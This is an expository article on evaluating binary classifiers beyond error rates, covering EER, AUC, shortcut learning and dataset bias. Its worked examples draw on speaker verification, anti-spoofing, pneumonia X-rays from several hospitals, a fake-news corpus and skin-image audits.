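# What a classifier's scores depend on: evaluation beyond error rates

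## What does an error rate measure, and what does it leave out?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A binary classifier chooses between two categories, such as spam and legitimate email, or live and synthesised voices on the telephone. By convention, one category is called the positive class and the other the negative class. Most binary classifiers compute a score for each input, a number that is higher when the input looks more like the positive class. Whoever runs the classifier then chooses a threshold and treats every input that scores above it as positive.

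Researchers evaluate a classifier by running it on test examples whose correct labels they already know and counting the mistakes. They usually use the resulting error rate to decide which of two methods is better, and a low enough one often persuades people that a problem is solved. But a classifier may reach a low error rate by responding either to the property its makers care about or to something that happened to accompany that property in the data, such as background noise or the length of a text. Researchers have several tools for telling these cases apart, and most of them use the classifier's individual scores, which contain much relevant information that the error rate leaves out.

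### From scores to error rates

A classifier can miss a positive input by calling it negative, or raise a false alarm by calling a negative input positive. The miss rate is the share of positives it misses, and the false alarm rate is the share of negatives it calls positive. When a bank checks a caller's voice, a miss locks out the real customer and a false alarm lets in somebody else. For this reason, *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021) treats the miss rate as a stand-in for convenience and the false alarm rate as a stand-in for security.

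The threshold sets the balance between them. In an invented test set of eight items, the four positives score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four negatives score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Threshold | Positives missed | Negatives called positive | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.6 and 0.3 | none | 50% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.25 | none | 0.7 and 0.4 | 0% | 50% |

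At a threshold of 0.5, the miss rate and the false alarm rate are both 25%. This shared value is the equal error rate (EER), which is 0% for a perfect classifier and 50% for one that guesses. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate, which is 100% minus the miss rate, against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under that curve (AUC) is the share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive scores higher. In the example, the positive scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

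To find the equal error rate (EER), an evaluator uses the labels after the test to choose the threshold at which the false alarm and miss rates are equal, but a working system needs its threshold in advance. For that reason, *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026), a study of recognising people by their heartbeat, recommends fixing a tolerable false alarm rate and reporting the hit rate at that point. It keeps the EER for quick comparisons under the same test protocol.

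All these measures can be computed from the scores and the labels alone. *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to justify studying scores directly. The EER and the AUC depend only on the labels and the order of the scores. Squaring all eight scores in the example changes neither figure, because squaring keeps the order of positive numbers. *Joint PLDA for Simultaneous Modeling of Two Factors* (2018) states the general rule for the EER, which is that no transformation that preserves the order of the scores can affect it.

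The error rate and similar measures use only two columns, the classifier's outputs and the correct labels. Neither column records the noise in a recording or the camera used for a photograph. Two classifiers with identical columns therefore get identical results on all these measures, even if they respond to different features of the input. Adding test examples or summarizing the same columns differently cannot supply the missing information.

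### The EER of two normal distributions

A simple model makes the link between scores and the EER exact. Suppose that the scores of each class follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that both curves have the same standard deviation σ. Write d for the class gap, the mean score of the positives minus the mean score of the negatives. By symmetry the miss rate and the false alarm rate are equal when the threshold sits halfway between the two means. A positive then falls below the threshold if its score lies more than d/2 under the mean of its class, which is d/(2σ) standard deviations. Hence

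EER = Φ(−d/(2σ)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, derive the same result with the gap already expressed in standard deviations. Sahidullah and colleagues print it as Φ(−d/2), which holds only when σ is 1.

If genuine voices score 3 on average and synthetic ones 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, then d = 2 and the EER is Φ(−1), or 15.9%. If the standard deviation doubles and the means stay the same, the EER rises to Φ(−0.5), or 30.9%. The EER depends on the ratio of the gap between the means to the standard deviation, so an evaluator cannot tell from a higher EER whether genuine voices now score lower, synthetic ones score higher, or both have become more variable.

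Some changes don't affect the EER. If a new telephone line adds 1 to every score in the first case, the gap and the spread stay the same, so the EER is still 15.9%. But a bank that keeps its threshold at 2 now accepts half of all synthetic voices, because their mean score has risen to 2.

Van Leeuwen and Brümmer observe that speaker recognition data generally don't show the equal spread the model assumes, though their own data come close. They tested one system on 25 lists of telephone speech, with recordings that ranged from five seconds to a whole side of a conversation. On suitably scaled axes, equal spread predicts a straight error curve with a slope of −1, and they measured an average slope of −0.99. The formula is a good guide to how the quantities are related, but it is less reliable for computing an EER, which can be found by counting errors.

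### Two detectors with the same error rate

In an invented example, a test set contains 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative recordings. A faint hum is present in 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. Detector A responds to the property of interest and errs on 10% of the recordings with the hum and 10% of those without it. Detector B labels a recording positive if it has the hum and negative if it doesn't.

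Detectors A and B each make 200 mistakes. B misses the 100 positives without a hum and raises a false alarm on the 100 negatives with a hum. Both detectors are 90% accurate, with a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 10%. If each outputs only a score of 1 or 0, their ROC curves are also identical, with an AUC of 0.9.

In a second test set, the hum is present in half of the positives and half of the negatives. Detector A is still 90% accurate, but B falls to 50%, which is chance level. In a third set, the association is reversed, with the hum in 10% of positives and 90% of negatives. A stays at 90%, and B drops to 10%.

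The first test set is enough to find the difference if someone recorded which items had the hum. The errors in that set can then be split by whether the hum was present, without using the second and third sets.

| Items in the first test set | Number | Errors of A | Errors of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives with the hum | 900 | 90 | 0 |
| Positives without the hum | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Negatives with the hum | 100 | 10 | 100 |
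| Negatives without the hum | 900 | 90 | 0 |
| All | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |

On the 200 items where hum and label disagree, detector B is wrong every time and A is wrong 20 times. The overall error rate didn't show this because such items make up only a tenth of the set. If the hum had accompanied every positive and no negative, there would have been no such items, and B would have scored a 0% error rate.

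Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) built a real version of this example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when position no longer went with shape. At least three rules would have solved the original task: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) or looking at the location. The standard practice of randomly splitting one collection into training and test examples cannot show which rule the network learned, because any pattern that holds in one part also holds in the other. The rule a network learns also depends on its design. This network was fully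 connected, meaning that each unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the layer before. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the picture, could not have relied on location.

### Nuisance variables, dataset bias and shortcuts

The hum and the location are nuisance variables, meaning properties of an input or its origin that the classifier is not meant to rely on. Whether a property is a nuisance depends on the classifier's purpose. Background noise is a nuisance for a program that recognises speakers, but a program that recognises places is meant to use it. Dataset bias here means an association between a nuisance variable and the label that comes from how people gathered the data. A shortcut is a nuisance variable that a trained model uses to predict the label. A dataset can be biased without a particular model using the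 nuisance variable. In the first invented test set, the bias is the same for both detectors, but only B exploits it.

Dataset bias often arises when positives and negatives come from different sources, which are easier to recognise than one might expect. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to name which of twelve well-known image collections a picture came from, and it was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. To remove differences in the choice of scene, they repeated the test using only cars cropped from five of the collections. The classifier still named the right collection 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Such differences between collections do no harm as long as each class draws on every collection equally. But if the pictures of healthy patients come from one hospital and those of sick patients from another, a classifier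 can separate the two groups by recognising the hospital. Geirhos and colleagues mention a pneumonia detector that performed better because it could recognise which hospital each X-ray came from.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) concludes from earlier work that reliance on shortcuts is not solved by larger datasets and models, or by self-supervised training, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. When a model depends on a shortcut, its accuracy can drop sharply where the shortcut changes or vanishes. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the damage is worst in small subgroups of the data.

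The word "bias" has other meanings that are easily confused with this one. In debates about fairness, a biased system treats groups of people unequally, for example a face recogniser that fails more often on members of a minority. In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimator's average result and the true value, and machine-learning textbooks also use the word for errors that stem from overly simple model assumptions. One variable can be involved in more than one kind of bias. Suppose a speaker-recognition test mostly pairs men with women when it needs two different people. Gender then helps to predict the label, which is dataset bias. If a system being tested also rejects genuine female customers more often than male ones, that is unfairness, and correcting the test pairs would not by itself fix it.

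Psychologists have known this problem for more than a century and named it after a horse, Clever Hans. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, gave daily shows in a Berlin courtyard at which Hans tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof, and several noted zoologists were convinced. Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911) reports tests in which investigators showed Hans cards with numbers on them. He got 98% of 42 answers right when the questioner knew the number, but 8% of 49 when nobody present knew it. When he wore large blinders, he was right 89% of the time if he could see the questioner and 6% of the time if he could not. Pfungst eventually spotted the cue. Questioners bent forward slightly after asking the question, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, and he stopped. Von Osten did this without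 being aware of it. Hans would have had a low error rate at the courtyard shows, because the questioner there nearly always knew the answer.

### Two speech tasks

Much of the detailed work on scores comes from two tasks in speech technology. The first is anti-spoofing, which means telling genuine human speech from synthetic speech or speech that software has converted to sound like another person. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known test bed, the logical access part of the ASVspoof 2019 database. In its scenario, an attacker feeds artificial speech directly into a telephone banking line. The genuine recordings come from 107 English speakers in a sound-treated room. The training data contain 2,580 genuine utterances and 22,800 artificial ones from six synthesis and conversion systems. The evaluation data contain 7,355 genuine utterances and 63,882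 artificial ones from thirteen systems, eleven of which do not appear in training. No speaker appears in both sets.

With these proportions, a detector that called everything artificial would be 90% accurate, which is one reason researchers in this field report the EER instead of plain accuracy. The EER does not help with the other weakness of such data, which is that the two classes were produced differently. The human speech was recorded through a microphone and the artificial speech was generated by software, so the amount of silence or noise may differ between them for reasons that have little to do with how human a voice sounds. Sahidullah and colleagues, two of whom helped to build the database, acknowledge that critics of their past data collections were right about this.

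The second task is speaker verification: deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. Each test item, or trial, is a pair of recordings, and same-speaker pairs are the positive class. A nuisance variable here is often a property of the pair, such as whether both speakers are of the same gender. *VoxCeleb* (Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman, 2017) introduced the usual dataset, which has 153,516 utterances by 1,251 celebrities. An automatic pipeline collected them from YouTube videos by matching faces to names and lip movements to sound. The dataset also records each speaker's gender and nationality, taken from Wikipedia. Such recorded facts about an example, other than its content and label, are its metadata. In the first experiments, on 40 people whose names begin with E, the best system reached an EER of 7.8%, which under the normal model corresponds to a class gap of 2.8 standard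 deviations. *VoxCeleb2* (2018) added more than a million utterances from over 6,000 people, and researchers commonly train on the second set and test on the first. Some same-speaker pairs in the standard test lists are cut from a single video, so the room and microphone match as well as the voice.

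## Can the label be predicted from the metadata alone?

In the invented hum example, a rule based only on whether a recording contains the hum correctly labels 90% of the first test set. Such a rule is a metadata-only baseline, a predictor that uses only nuisance variables, not the content of the input. It is the easiest check to run on a dataset, because it doesn't need the classifier and often requires only a table of counts.

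To build a baseline from one metadata variable with a few possible values, such as the hospital or the recording device, an analyst computes the share of positives for each value in the training data and uses it as the score for every test item with that value. For several variables, the analyst can train a small model, such as a logistic regression. The analyst then compares the baseline's AUC or EER with the real classifier's on the same test set. The test items must be new to the baseline too. Otherwise, it could memorize the labels through a variable with thousands of values, such as a patient number.

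### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues mention. Zech and colleagues trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays and tested them within and across three American hospital systems, using 158,323 X-rays in total.

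| Hospital system | X-rays | With pneumonia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University Network for Patient Care | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

Zech and colleagues offer two reasons for the high share of positive cases at Mount Sinai. First, most of its X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Second, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports at Mount Sinai and NIH, and the Mount Sinai version counted a case as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. So part of the gap may come from the labeling rather than from how ill the patients were.

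Zech and colleagues trained networks on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data, and on both together, holding back a fifth of the patients at each of these sites for testing. They used the Indiana data only as an outside test. The table gives the AUC for each combination of training and test data. The last row is a baseline that ignores the image and ranks X-rays by their hospital's pneumonia rate.

| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana |
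|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Hospital only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.5 |

The baseline gives every X-ray from the same hospital the same score, so its AUC within any one hospital is 0.5. On the pooled test its AUC was 0.861 (95% confidence interval 0.855 to 0.866). Zech and colleagues added the baseline only after outside reviewers had seen the analysis.

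Anyone can rebuild this figure from the counts in the first table. Treat every Mount Sinai X-ray as a positive call and every NIH X-ray as a negative one. The hit rate is 14,515 out of 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia, or 91.5%. The false alarm rate is 27,881 out of 138,648 X-rays without it, or 20.1%. When a score takes only two values, the ROC curve consists of two straight lines that meet at this one point, and the area under them is

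AUC = (1 + hit rate − false alarm rate)/2 = (1 + 0.915 − 0.201)/2 = 0.857.

This calculation counts a pair of X-rays from the same hospital as half a success, because the baseline can't rank them. The published 0.861 is slightly higher because it comes from the test patients alone, while the counts cover all patients.

The same counts help explain why the jointly trained network reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test. It was hardly better at finding pneumonia within either hospital than the networks trained on one site, and its AUC at NIH was slightly lower. But of all pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, 73.1% combine a Mount Sinai positive with an NIH negative, 18.4% lie within Mount Sinai, 6.8% lie within NIH, and 1.7% combine an NIH positive with a Mount Sinai negative. A model that put every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and ranked the X-rays within each hospital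 as well as the joint network did, would have an AUC of 0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733, or 0.929. Recognising the hospital is therefore enough to account for nearly all of the joint network's advantage on the pooled test.

The X-rays reveal which hospital they came from. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of the NIH test X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right. There were others. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Within Mount Sinai, another network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department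 (32.8%). Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours.

To test whether a difference in prevalence between hospitals makes a network use the hospital to predict the label, they drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two large sites. Overall prevalence was always 5%, and men and women had equal rates. Only the split of cases between the hospitals changed. In the table, the hospital-only column is calculated from the formula above, and the last two columns are their measurements.

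| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Hospital-only AUC | Network's AUC at the same two hospitals | Network's AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital alone predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on new patients from the same two hospitals. The balanced network did equally well on those patients and on Indiana's, but the other four all did worse at Indiana. The improvement at the original two hospitals is well established, since every network trained on an imbalanced cohort beat the balanced one there by a statistically significant margin. The decline at Indiana is less certain, because only 39 Indiana X-rays show pneumonia and the confidence intervals of the best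 and worst networks there overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730).

For the same reason, the original joint network's fall in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 is easy to misread. It still had the highest AUC of the three networks at Indiana, although those intervals overlap too. Pooling the hospitals may well have produced a slightly better detector, but the AUC of 0.931 was a poor estimate of how good it was.

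### A fake-news corpus with 99% accuracy

The ISOT corpus, also known as the "Fake and Real News" dataset, is among the most widely used for training fake-news detectors, and researchers routinely report accuracies of around 99% on it. It contains 21,417 genuine articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026) audited the corpus in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, treating fake articles as the positive class. Verma mostly reports F1, the harmonic mean of the hit rate and the precision (the share of items called positive that are positive). A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1.

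Every article in the corpus has a subject field, and a classifier that saw this field and none of the text reached an F1 of 1.000. All genuine articles have the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and all fake ones have one of six other values, such as "politics" or "left-news". Because no subject occurs in both classes, nobody can use this corpus to check whether a detector would still work if the subject were held fixed.

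Text classifiers usually don't see this field, so the result is less of a problem for them than it sounds. Part of the perfect score also comes from the naming habits of whoever compiled the data, since "politicsNews" and "politics" look like two names for the same topic. It matters more whether the text also gives away the source. Verma found two ways the text can inflate results. The Reuters name appears in 99.21% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and in an ordinary random split, 19.37% of the test articles also occur word for word in the training set.

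The F1 of a logistic regression on words and word pairs fell only from 0.9935 on the raw titles and texts to 0.9814 after Verma deleted the agency's name and the duplicates. It was still 0.9263 without the 1,000 most informative words, and 0.9334 with only 543 training articles, 2% of the total. The strongest remaining signs of a genuine article included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are habits of a news agency, while "video", "featured" and "getty" pointed to a fake one. Verma concludes that the classifiers recognise a house style, spread too widely across the vocabulary to be filtered out word by word.

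Verma then tested the classifiers on subjects they had not seen in training. The best linear classifier's F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Much of this drop occurred because only 11.9% of the articles in the new test were fake, compared with 46.1% before, and precision drops when positives are rare. When Verma resampled the genuine articles to restore the old proportion, the F1 was 0.9427, still below the original score.

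DistilBERT, a pretrained language model with about 66 million parameters, did better than the linear classifiers on the random split (0.9993) but far worse on new subjects (0.2592, or 0.6886 with the old proportion restored), where it labelled nearly everything fake. It scored 0.9995 on the validation set, which Verma drew from the training subjects, so a developer who followed the usual procedure would have had no warning of this failure.

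Finally, Verma trained on the whole corpus and tested on LIAR, a separate collection of 1,267 political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The three models had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57, and all were less accurate than a rule that calls every statement true. The LIAR statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles, so the change in length may explain some of the failure. But a detector that had learned to judge truth from the text should have kept some of its skill.

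The linear part of the audit took about twelve minutes on one ordinary processor. Verma recommends that future studies of such corpora report a metadata-only baseline and the result of training on 1 or 2% of the data.

### Utility and detectability

The subject field can be a shortcut only if it is associated with the label and a model can infer it from the text. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) present an auditing framework, G-AUDIT, in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. G-AUDIT takes a dataset with its labels and metadata and gives each recorded attribute a separate number for each condition.

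The first number is utility, which measures how much knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y. This is the mutual information

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the entropy of the label, a measure of how uncertain it is, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Drenkow and colleagues rescale it so that an attribute identical to the label has a utility of 1, and correct for the number of categories, because an attribute with many values matches labels by luck more often. Utility needs only the metadata and the labels. It is a metadata-only baseline expressed as information instead of an error rate.

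The second number, detectability, measures how well a network can predict the attribute from the input. It is the mutual information between the network's predictions and the true values. Each item's prediction comes from a network that did not train on it.

When the input reflects the label, as a skin image reflects a disease, a network may be able to guess the metadata from the label. If most of the malignant images come from one year, for example, it could guess the year by recognising the disease, which would make the year look more detectable than it is. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate networks on the malignant and the benign images. They don't do this when the label depends on the input, as in predicting death from a patient's measurements, because looking only at patients with the same outcome can create an association that doesn't otherwise exist. Among patients who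 died, for instance, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated in general.

They applied the method to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, with the labels reduced to malignant and benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
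| Age of patient | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes have nothing to do with the patient. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that they stand in for the camera or the clinic. They had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, but the networks could still infer the original height. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the attributes most likely to cause trouble. Similarly, when the task was to spot stigmatising language in medical notes, the clinical specialty carried more information about the label than the patient's race or sex in two of the three tasks.

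A utility of 0.05 is a weak association. If two yes/no variables are each split evenly, a mutual information of 0.05 bits means that they agree on about 63% of items. To test how much such a weak association could affect a classifier, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images that any network can detect. They varied how closely the mark followed the label in training, and then tested on images where the relation was reversed. When the mark's utility matched that of the year or the image size, the reversal lowered the AUC by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because networks can't detect the real attributes perfectly, and the relation between those attributes and the disease will seldom reverse completely at a new clinic.

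### A classifier built from one nuisance feature

The metadata often omits the variable that matters. Speech datasets, for example, rarely list how much noise or silence each file contains, but software can estimate both from the recording. For such cases, Sahidullah and colleagues propose a nuisance classifier, a deliberately crude model for predicting the label from one measured feature, w.

They fit two probability models to the training data, one to the values of w among the positives and one to the values among the negatives. Each is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves that can follow a distribution with several peaks. The score of a test item is the log-likelihood ratio

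ℓ = log [ p(w | positive) / p(w | negative) ],

the logarithm of how many times more probable the measured value is under one model than under the other. If 15% of a recording is silence, and that value is three times as probable for genuine speech as for synthetic speech, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A value equally common in both classes gets a score of 0. The ratio is more flexible than a threshold on w itself. If synthetic recordings had either very little or very much silence, with genuine ones in between, no single threshold on the amount of silence would separate them, but the ratio would.

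A database designer wants the nuisance classifier to have an EER of 50%, rather than the low EER wanted from an ordinary classifier. An EER above 50% is no better than one the same amount below it. It means that the feature was associated with one class in the training data and with the other in the test data, which would mislead any classifier that had learned to use it.

The nuisance classifier separated human from artificial recordings in the ASVspoof 2019 data with an EER of 20.45% when it used only the share of each file that contains no speech. When it used the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the loudness of the speech with that of the background, the EER was 34.14%.

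Sahidullah and colleagues also report the class gap in the nuisance scores, which is 1.430 for the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.256 for the share of non-speech. They call the signal-to-noise ratio the more pronounced problem because its gap is larger, but the observed error rates put the two features in the opposite order. The gaps are not comparable because the scores for the two features spread over very different ranges. Sahidullah and colleagues' EER formula, which leaves out the standard deviation, predicts 23.7% for the signal-to-noise ratio and 44.9% for non-speech, which is far from the observed rates and in the wrong order.

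The paper gives the spread as 1.739 and 0.162, in a row labelled as the variance. If these are variances, the full formula predicts EERs of about 29% and 38%, still in the wrong order. If they are standard deviations, it predicts 34.0% and 21.5%, close to the observed 34.14% and 20.45%. The close match for both features suggests that the row is mislabelled and that dividing by the spread restores the right ranking. If the label is correct, the scores must be far from normally distributed, and the formula doesn't apply to them. Either way, the EER found by counting errors is the more reliable figure for comparing features, and non-speech is the larger problem of the two.

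### A shortcut on offer

A high baseline shows that a shortcut is available in the data, but not that a particular model uses it. The baseline is computed without the model, so it is the same for detectors A and B. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* quotes Mathias Unberath, the senior researcher on G-AUDIT, as saying that developers have little control over which features a model uses. Showing what a model has learned requires other evidence. Zech and colleagues, for example, had to train new networks on the engineered cohorts to show that prevalence changed what a network learned.

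Comparing the two AUCs also doesn't show how much a classifier relies on the shortcut. The joint pneumonia network beat the hospital-only baseline by 0.07, but recognising the hospital could still account for most of its result. A classifier that does worse than the baseline may be using the shortcut badly.

A baseline close to chance is reassuring only about the variables it includes. Nobody had thought to check the manufacturer of the X-ray machine until Zech and colleagues looked through the images by hand. Variables that are uninformative separately can also predict the label together. Suppose a clinic with two scanners examines its sick patients on the first scanner in the morning and on the second in the afternoon, and its healthy patients the other way round. Then neither the scanner nor the time of day predicts the diagnosis, but the two together predict it perfectly. A baseline that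 tests each variable separately would score 50% on both, whereas a small decision tree trained on both would find the pattern.

Some variables that predict the label are also legitimate evidence. In the skin images, age had a higher utility than sex or place on the body, and a dermatologist may have good reason to consider a patient's age. Drenkow and colleagues say someone who knows the field has to decide whether a high-ranking attribute is a flaw in the dataset or something a model can reasonably use.

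## What do error rates by subgroup show, and when does a pooled figure mislead?

To see how a nuisance variable affects a particular classifier, an analyst can split the test items by that variable and compute an error rate for each part. A metadata-only baseline can't show this because it doesn't involve the classifier. Sahidullah and colleagues split the test items this way for a speaker verification system, and its equal error rate ranged from 0.11% to 2.63% depending on which pairs of recordings they included.

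### One system, eight error rates

Sahidullah and colleagues tested ECAPA, a neural network that turns a recording into a list of numbers describing the voice. The score for a pair of recordings is the cosine similarity of their two lists, which is higher the more alike the lists are. They trained the network on VoxCeleb2 and scored 290,743 same-speaker pairs and 290,737 different-speaker pairs from the original VoxCeleb collection. They then sorted the pairs by whether the two recordings came from the same YouTube video and whether the speakers shared a gender and a country. Two recordings of one person always match in gender and country, so the same-speaker pairs were divided only by whether both recordings came from one video.

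| Different-speaker pairs | EER against same-speaker pairs from one video | EER against same-speaker pairs from different videos |
|---|---|---|
| Other gender, other country | 0.11% | 0.69% |
| Other gender, same country | 0.13% | 0.83% |
| Same gender, other country | 0.24% | 1.59% |
| Same gender, same country | 0.39% | 2.63% |

All eight cells use the same system and scores, and differ only in which scores they include. Two clips from the same video share a room and microphone as well as a voice, so taking each positive pair from one video raises the positives' scores. Two women usually sound more alike than a woman and a man, so restricting the negatives to one gender raises their scores and brings them closer to the positives. Under the normal model, the gap between the classes shrinks from 6.1 standard deviations in the easiest cell to 3.9 in the hardest.

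In every row, the EER is more than six times as high when the same-speaker pairs come from different videos. The choice of negatives matters less, changing the EER by a factor of about 3.5 to 4 between the top and bottom rows. Any mixture of these pairs has an EER between 0.11% and 2.63%, depending on the proportions. Two published EERs from different lists of pairs are therefore weak evidence of which system is better.

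Sahidullah and colleagues recommend making both same-speaker and different-speaker pairs hard. A detector that compared only the sound of the rooms would do well on same-speaker pairs from one session, and on different-speaker pairs that combine a noisy airport with a silent office. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs regular evaluations of speaker recognition, often pairs recordings of one person made with different handsets or in different languages, and commonly leaves out pairs of speakers of opposite gender.

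Some engineers object that a real voice-checking service does meet impostors of the other gender and customers who always call from the same phone. Sahidullah and colleagues answer that the reason for rejecting an impostor may not matter to such a service, but that research should produce knowledge that holds when the convenient cues are missing. The objection is also weaker for security, because a fraudster can choose a victim of the same gender.

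### A pooled AUC can err in either direction

Easy pairs lower an error rate, but mixing data can also make a classifier look worse than it is. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, explain both effects with a medical test used at two centres. The test reads higher at one centre but separates the sick from the healthy equally well at both. The centre is a covariate, a recorded variable that may affect the result. In one version of the example, 36% of the people at one centre and 83% at the other are sick. In the other, half are sick at both.

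Suppose that the two sites are equally large. At site one, scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for the negatives and mean 1 for the positives. At site two, every score is 2 higher. The AUC within each site is Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. The pooled AUC also includes pairs of one positive and one negative from different sites.

| Pair | Chance that the positive scores higher | Share of pairs, 36% and 83% positive | Share of pairs, 50% positive at both |
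|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the same site | 0.76 | 39% | 50% |
| Positive from site two, negative from site one | 0.98 | 55% | 25% |
| Positive from site one, negative from site two | 0.24 | 6% | 25% |
| Pooled AUC | | 0.85 | 0.69 |

When the two sites have 36% and 83% positives and the second has the higher scores, it also has most of the positives, so more than half of the pairs are nearly certain to be ranked correctly because of the site. This is how the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.931 on pooled X-rays. With 50% positives at both sites, the site carries no information about the label, and a site-only baseline would score exactly 0.5. The pooled AUC is then too low, because the difference between the sites adds variation unrelated to the label. If the site with the higher scores had 36% positives and the other had 83%, the pooled AUC would be 0.49, about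 the same as guessing, although the classifier works equally well at both sites.

Using a single threshold for both sites causes a similar problem. At a threshold of 1.5, site one has a false alarm rate of 7% and a hit rate of 31%, while site two has a false alarm rate of 69% and a hit rate of 93%. A pooled error rate would not describe the performance at either site.

The fall in AUC when both sites have the same share of positives is a problem for balanced test sets, the usual remedy for dataset bias. Prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein used to screen for prostate cancer, is a real example. Older men have more of it on average and are also more likely to have cancer, so part of PSA's apparent accuracy on an ordinary ROC curve comes from age. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, used data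 from a study of American physicians in which researchers had matched each of 429 men who developed prostate cancer with three men of nearly the same age who did not. Matching breaks the link between age and cancer, but PSA still varies with age, so the pooled curve for matched data is too low and the analysis must also adjust for age.

### Comparing like with like

The covariate-adjusted ROC curve compares each positive only with negatives that share its value of the nuisance variable. Write z for that value and s for the score of a positive, and let F_z(s) be the share of negatives with value z that score below s. This is the positive's percentile among comparable negatives. The adjusted curve at a false alarm rate f is

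AROC(f) = P(1 − F_z(s) ≤ f),

the share of positives that lie in the top f of the negatives with their own value of z. It is also the hit rate an operator would get by setting a separate threshold for each value of z, so that the false alarm rate is f everywhere.

Janes and colleagues estimate the curve in two steps:

1. Estimate how the scores of the negatives are distributed for each value of z, and use this to find the percentile of every positive. If z has few values, such as two sites, the negatives at each site supply the distribution directly. If z is continuous, such as age, the analyst can regress the negatives' scores on it, s = β₀ + β₁z + ε, and take the distribution from the residuals ε.
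2. Plot the cumulative distribution of these percentiles, counted from the top. The average percentile of the positives is the adjusted AUC.

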